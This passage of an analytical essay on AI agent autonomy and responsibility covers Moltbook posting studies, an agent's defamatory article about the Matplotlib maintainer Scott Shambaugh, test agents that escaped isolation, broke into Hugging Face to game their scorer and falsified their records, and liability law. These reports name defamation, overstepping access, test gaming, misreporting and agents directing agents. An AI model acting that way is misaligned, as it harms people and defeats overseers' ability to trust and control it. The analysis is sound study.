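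They also found that Moltbook changed its instructions on 5 February, in the middle of Li's fourteen days, telling agents to check the site every half hour instead of every four hours. An agent that posted on schedule at every check for four days under the old instructions and five days under the new ones would score about 1.2. Li would have classed it as human-influenced, even though it had only followed its instructions.

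Li's main check on the method used an outage. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours at the start of February and cancelled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7 per cent were irregular, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li takes this as confirmation that people were running the irregular agents. But Li also explains a rise in regular posting after the outage by saying that timer-driven agents needed no reconfiguration and returned before human operators did. These accounts contradict each other. If the site cancelled every login, no agent could return until its owner acted, so the first to return were those with attentive owners.

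Li also looked for the first account to post each of six viral themes, and concluded that the stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven". None of the themes began with an agent classed as autonomous. Talk of consciousness, the crustacean religion and cryptocurrency promotion began with irregular accounts, and the manifestos against humanity began with one in the middle range. Li could not classify the other two originators from their timing. This is weak evidence that humans drove the stories, because only 15.3 per cent of the classified agents counted as autonomous. Four classified agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones about 51 per cent of the time (0.847⁴).

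The best-supported case is the agents' habit of writing about "my human". The evidence comes from Moltbook's own instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with, and it doesn't depend on timing.

Lewis draws the opposite conclusion from speed. An agent called eudaemon_0 once posted two comments of more than 700 characters less than a thousandth of a second apart, and she argues that such patterns rule out a human puppeteer. They rule out a person typing the comments, but a person could still have decided what a program should post. Li found four accounts that produced 32 per cent of all the comments collected in the early period. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that the accounts belonged to a coordinated operation run by script, which would mean that the comments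 were written automatically but served a human purpose.

### What the instruction files explain

Timing can at best show what triggered a post. To find out why agents wrote what they did, Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files. Agents regularly downloaded a checklist from the site and worked through it, so the site's owners could change the behaviour of thousands of agents by editing the checklist.

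On 8 February, Moltbook limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, and their average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. Around 1 March, agents were given a new checklist with an instruction not to post just because it had been a while, and posts per day fell by 48 per cent. Advice outside the checklist, such as to upvote good posts, seemed to make little difference.

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents carry out steps and ignore suggestions, but the evidence is uneven. If the site enforced the February limits, the agents had no choice, so the fall is weak evidence of how they treat instructions. The March checklist changed several things at once, and only four days of data follow it. It also made upvoting an explicit step, yet the share of comments with any upvotes rose only from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent. The fall in posting is large enough to suggest that the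 wording mattered, but a controlled test that gave some agents the old checklist and others the new one over the same days would be better evidence.

Some habits, including a flattering tone and very similar self-descriptions, persisted through every change to the files. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute these habits to the language models. If they are right, Moltbook's staff and the models' developers each supplied part of the outside design.

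The owner can supply another part through files that describe the agent's personality. *When Agents Talk* (2026) even calls a Moltbook agent a "programmable persona" whose creator determines what it believes and which topics it takes up. That is true of an owner who writes detailed files, but the paper acknowledges that others may leave the agent a lot of freedom. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no overlap between how owners described themselves on the social network X and how their agents described themselves on Moltbook. This suggests that many owners put little of themselves into their agents, though an owner can also deliberately design a character unlike their own.

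Agents also influenced one another. Lewis traces one idea to AI-Noon, the assistant of a Muslim household in Singapore, whose configuration included Sufi teachings and prayer reminders. AI-Noon compared computer error correction with *isnād*, the chain of narrators that Islamic scholars check before they accept a saying of Muhammad. Soon eudaemon_0 was using the idea to discuss how agents could verify one another's software and memories, and the idea spread across the site. Other agents later used the term in 4,618 posts and comments, 69 per cent of which mentioned neither AI-Noon nor eudaemon_0. Someone who read only one of those might well have thought the idea was its author's own. Perhaps nobody told eudaemon_0 to adopt the idea, but it had reached the site through an assistant that a family had set up to discuss religious teachings.

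### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a small change to make the library faster, and Shambaugh rejected it. The agent replied with a link to an article it had published accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, as Willison (2026) described on 12 February. The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

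Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces a statement from the agent's operator. The operator had set the agent up on OpenClaw as a "social experiment", tasking it with finding and fixing bugs in scientific software and submitting the fixes. The operator had also told it to schedule its own reminders and to blog frequently about its work and its dealings with programmers. After that, by this account, the operator sent it only messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

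The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. The operator's statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say", but this is in a list of denials, so the operator almost certainly left out a "not". When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator told it to act more professionally. The agent later published an apology.

The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it was right, not to let humans or AI bully it, to champion free speech, and not to be an asshole. None of these instructions called for an attack on anyone, but an agent with orders to blog about its work and to push back needed little further prompting to publish a complaint when Shambaugh turned it down.

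Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the article without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person wrote it or prompted it in an ordinary chat. The agent was active for 59 hours without a break, produced its research and long posts faster than a person could have, and wrote in a style quite unlike the operator's. These facts suggest that a person didn't write the article, but they don't show that the operator didn't direct it, because a one-sentence instruction could have led to the same work in the same style. The better evidence against direction is that the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator had wanted to cause trouble.

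One reason Shambaugh gives for suspecting a human author is an estimate that people posing as bots produced 54 per cent of the activity on Moltbook. The figure comes from Li, but it is actually the share of classifiable accounts that posted at irregular times, a test that would misclassify many programs as people.

The operator's account is hard to check. The operator is anonymous, and the only independent record is the agent's activity on GitHub, the code-hosting site. The published personality file could be incomplete or invented. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so that no company could see everything the agent was doing. The full log of messages to the agent would be the most useful evidence if someone other than the operator could authenticate it.

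Even with a complete log, it might be unclear how much of the agent's character came from the operator. OpenClaw's standard file contains an invitation for agents to revise their own personalities, and the operator did not know when the lines about standing firm and free speech first appeared. Shambaugh thinks the operator probably wrote some of the file and the agent added to it. If the agent wrote "Don't stand down" itself, the line was designed from outside in a weaker sense than if the operator had typed it. But the agent would still have been acting on the file's invitation and using a model that others had trained, and it had also read other agents' posts on Moltbook.

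One could learn more by running many copies of the agent with the same models, with and without the file's instruction not to stand down, and having someone reject their code. If only the copies with that instruction attacked the maintainer, we would know that it mattered, whoever wrote it.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI allowed two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned from six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They took no payment. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their account, but they say they noted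 any removal that was important to their conclusions.

OpenAI had given the agents computer-security exercises, some of which it had unintentionally made impossible, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main motive was to understand how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many agents had decided that they could not solve their exercise and hoped to make the scorer pass them anyway.

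This conclusion rests largely on the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked. That text is better evidence than Tom's blog because the agents wrote it before they acted and not in answer to an accusation. But the agents had also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, because they thought the scorer would read them. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications, all on a small scale, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they checked. The agents seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, and every attempt at falsification the investigators saw was meant to fool the scorer rather than people. Even so, investigators can no longer assume that a record is accurate just because a computer kept it, and should compare it with records the agents could not reach.

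Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, but the test had given them the aim of getting a passing score. Breaking in to learn about the scorer was therefore a subsidiary aim in Samuel's sense, though an extreme one. This explains less well why some agents ran experiments for the group even though these put their own exercises at risk. Wijk and colleagues say that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought the research would be broadly useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". OpenAI had not assigned that aim in the exercise, though training may have encouraged it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine whether particular training runs reinforce this sort of misbehaviour.

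Agents also directed other agents. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the total while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with it. Each of those nine was therefore directed from outside for part of the time, though the direction was internal if we treat all the agents in the tests as one system.

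### Whom people hold responsible

Investigators first ask what happened, but most people who hear about an incident also want to know whose fault it was. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told participants what had happened and asked them to rate each party's contribution from 0 to 100.

In the first study, 50 people from Britain and the United States read that a user asked an AI system to make money and that it did so by hacking into bank accounts. On average, they rated the AI 80.4 as a cause of the harm and the user 42.2. The average difference was 0.78 times the standard deviation of that difference across participants. They also blamed the AI more than the user (78.4 versus 45) and thought it was better able to foresee the result.

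The second study varied how much the user had decided. Carro and Lagnado report recruiting 159 people for it, but the three group sizes they give add up to 162.

| What the user chose | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal and the hacking | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| Only the goal of making money | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| Neither | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

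When the user ordered the hacking, participants saw the user as the main cause, although the AI carried it out. The standardised difference between user and AI was 0.52 for causality and 0.96 for blame. In the other two groups, participants saw the AI as the main cause, with differences of 0.69 and 0.58.

Carro and Lagnado attribute this pattern to the AI's autonomy. But the user also commits a crime in the first version and asks for something harmless in the second, so participants may have been responding to the user's guilt. Phillips and Shaw had similarly found that people blame a wrongdoer less when someone else intended the wrong. A version in which the user ordered the AI to use a particular method without knowing it was illegal would help separate the two explanations.

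The last two rows show more about where people locate the source of an act. In the third version, the AI also chose the goal, because it had worked out that money would increase its influence over society. Participants' ratings of how causal the AI was did not change significantly. They seem to have cared who chose the harmful means, and hardly at all whether the AI was pursuing somebody else's aim or its own. They also still gave the user nearly 50 points, even though the user had chosen no part of the plan.

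Further studies in the same series show that people judge humans and machines differently. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking, participants judged the human more causal than the AI had been for the same action. When the story mentioned the developer, participants judged the developer highly causal too, and they attributed less to the user but not to the AI. Another version divided the AI into a language model and the agent software that acted on its output, and participants saw the agent software as the greater cause.

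All these participants knew exactly who had decided what, but no outsider can establish that in the Shambaugh case. If the operator's story is true, the case resembles the second version, in which people mostly blame the AI. An operator who has given a cruel order therefore has a reason to tell such a story.

### Who has to pay

Courts and legislatures have so far refused to let a company or a user escape responsibility by blaming the machine. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduction after buying his ticket, contrary to the airline's policy. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, held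 the airline responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

A California statute, AB 316, has barred the same defence since January 2026. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still deny that it caused the harm, or argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that somebody else shares the fault.

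Neither rule settles whether the machine's action originated in the machine. The tribunal reached its decision without any evidence about how the chatbot worked. Under AB 316, an AI's autonomy would not excuse the defendant, but the statute does not deny that an AI can act autonomously. The law has long treated people in a similar way. An employer may have to pay for the carelessness of a delivery driver who was acting entirely of his own accord, and also for the damage when a driverless trolley rolls downhill. Liability therefore does not show whether whatever caused the harm acted on its own.

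If Shambaugh sued MJ Rathbun's operator in California, AB 316 would prevent the operator from pleading that the agent had acted autonomously, even if it had. But Shambaugh would first have to identify the operator. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls this the problem of "thin" identity, or how to connect an AI's action to a human who can answer for it.

Arbel and colleagues think the law will also need "thick" identity, a way of telling one AI agent from another, because holding humans liable will not always be enough. Agents already make many decisions that nobody reviews. Arbel and colleagues argue that agents also have goals that differ from those of their makers and users, because these goals emerge from training, instructions and accumulated memories that no human fully controls. An agent might cause harm in pursuit of its goal without telling anyone, and penalizing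 its owner would not discourage it. A penalty that interfered with the agent's own goal might discourage it, provided that the penalty fell on the right agent.

Arbel and colleagues' evidence that agents have goals of their own is weaker than this argument implies. A committee may be pursuing a task that somebody set it even though nobody fully controls what it recommends, and many of the goals they describe are steps towards a task that a user assigned. Their proposal can survive this objection because a penalty can work even if the agent's aims came from someone else. The agent only has to behave differently once harmful behaviour stops serving those aims, which is close to the test that Kenton and colleagues use to define an agent. Arbel and colleagues describe their reasoning as pragmatic and say it does not require AI systems to be conscious.

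Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and each of its official acts would carry a digital certificate identifying the company. Since agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, those in charge would have a reason to give authority only to agents that shared their aims. Companies that chose badly would waste their resources and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to pursue consistent goals and therefore to respond to fines. Their prediction concerns a market that does not yet exist, and it assumes that agents will aim to keep a company's resources over the long term.

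The Hugging Face attack shows why they think identification will be hard. About 700 agents took part, using more than one model, and some worked on assignments passed along through several other agents. A court could treat them as 700 offenders, as one, or as OpenAI's equipment. Giving an individual agent a failing grade on its exercise would have been a poor deterrent, because some agents had already risked failing for the group's sake.
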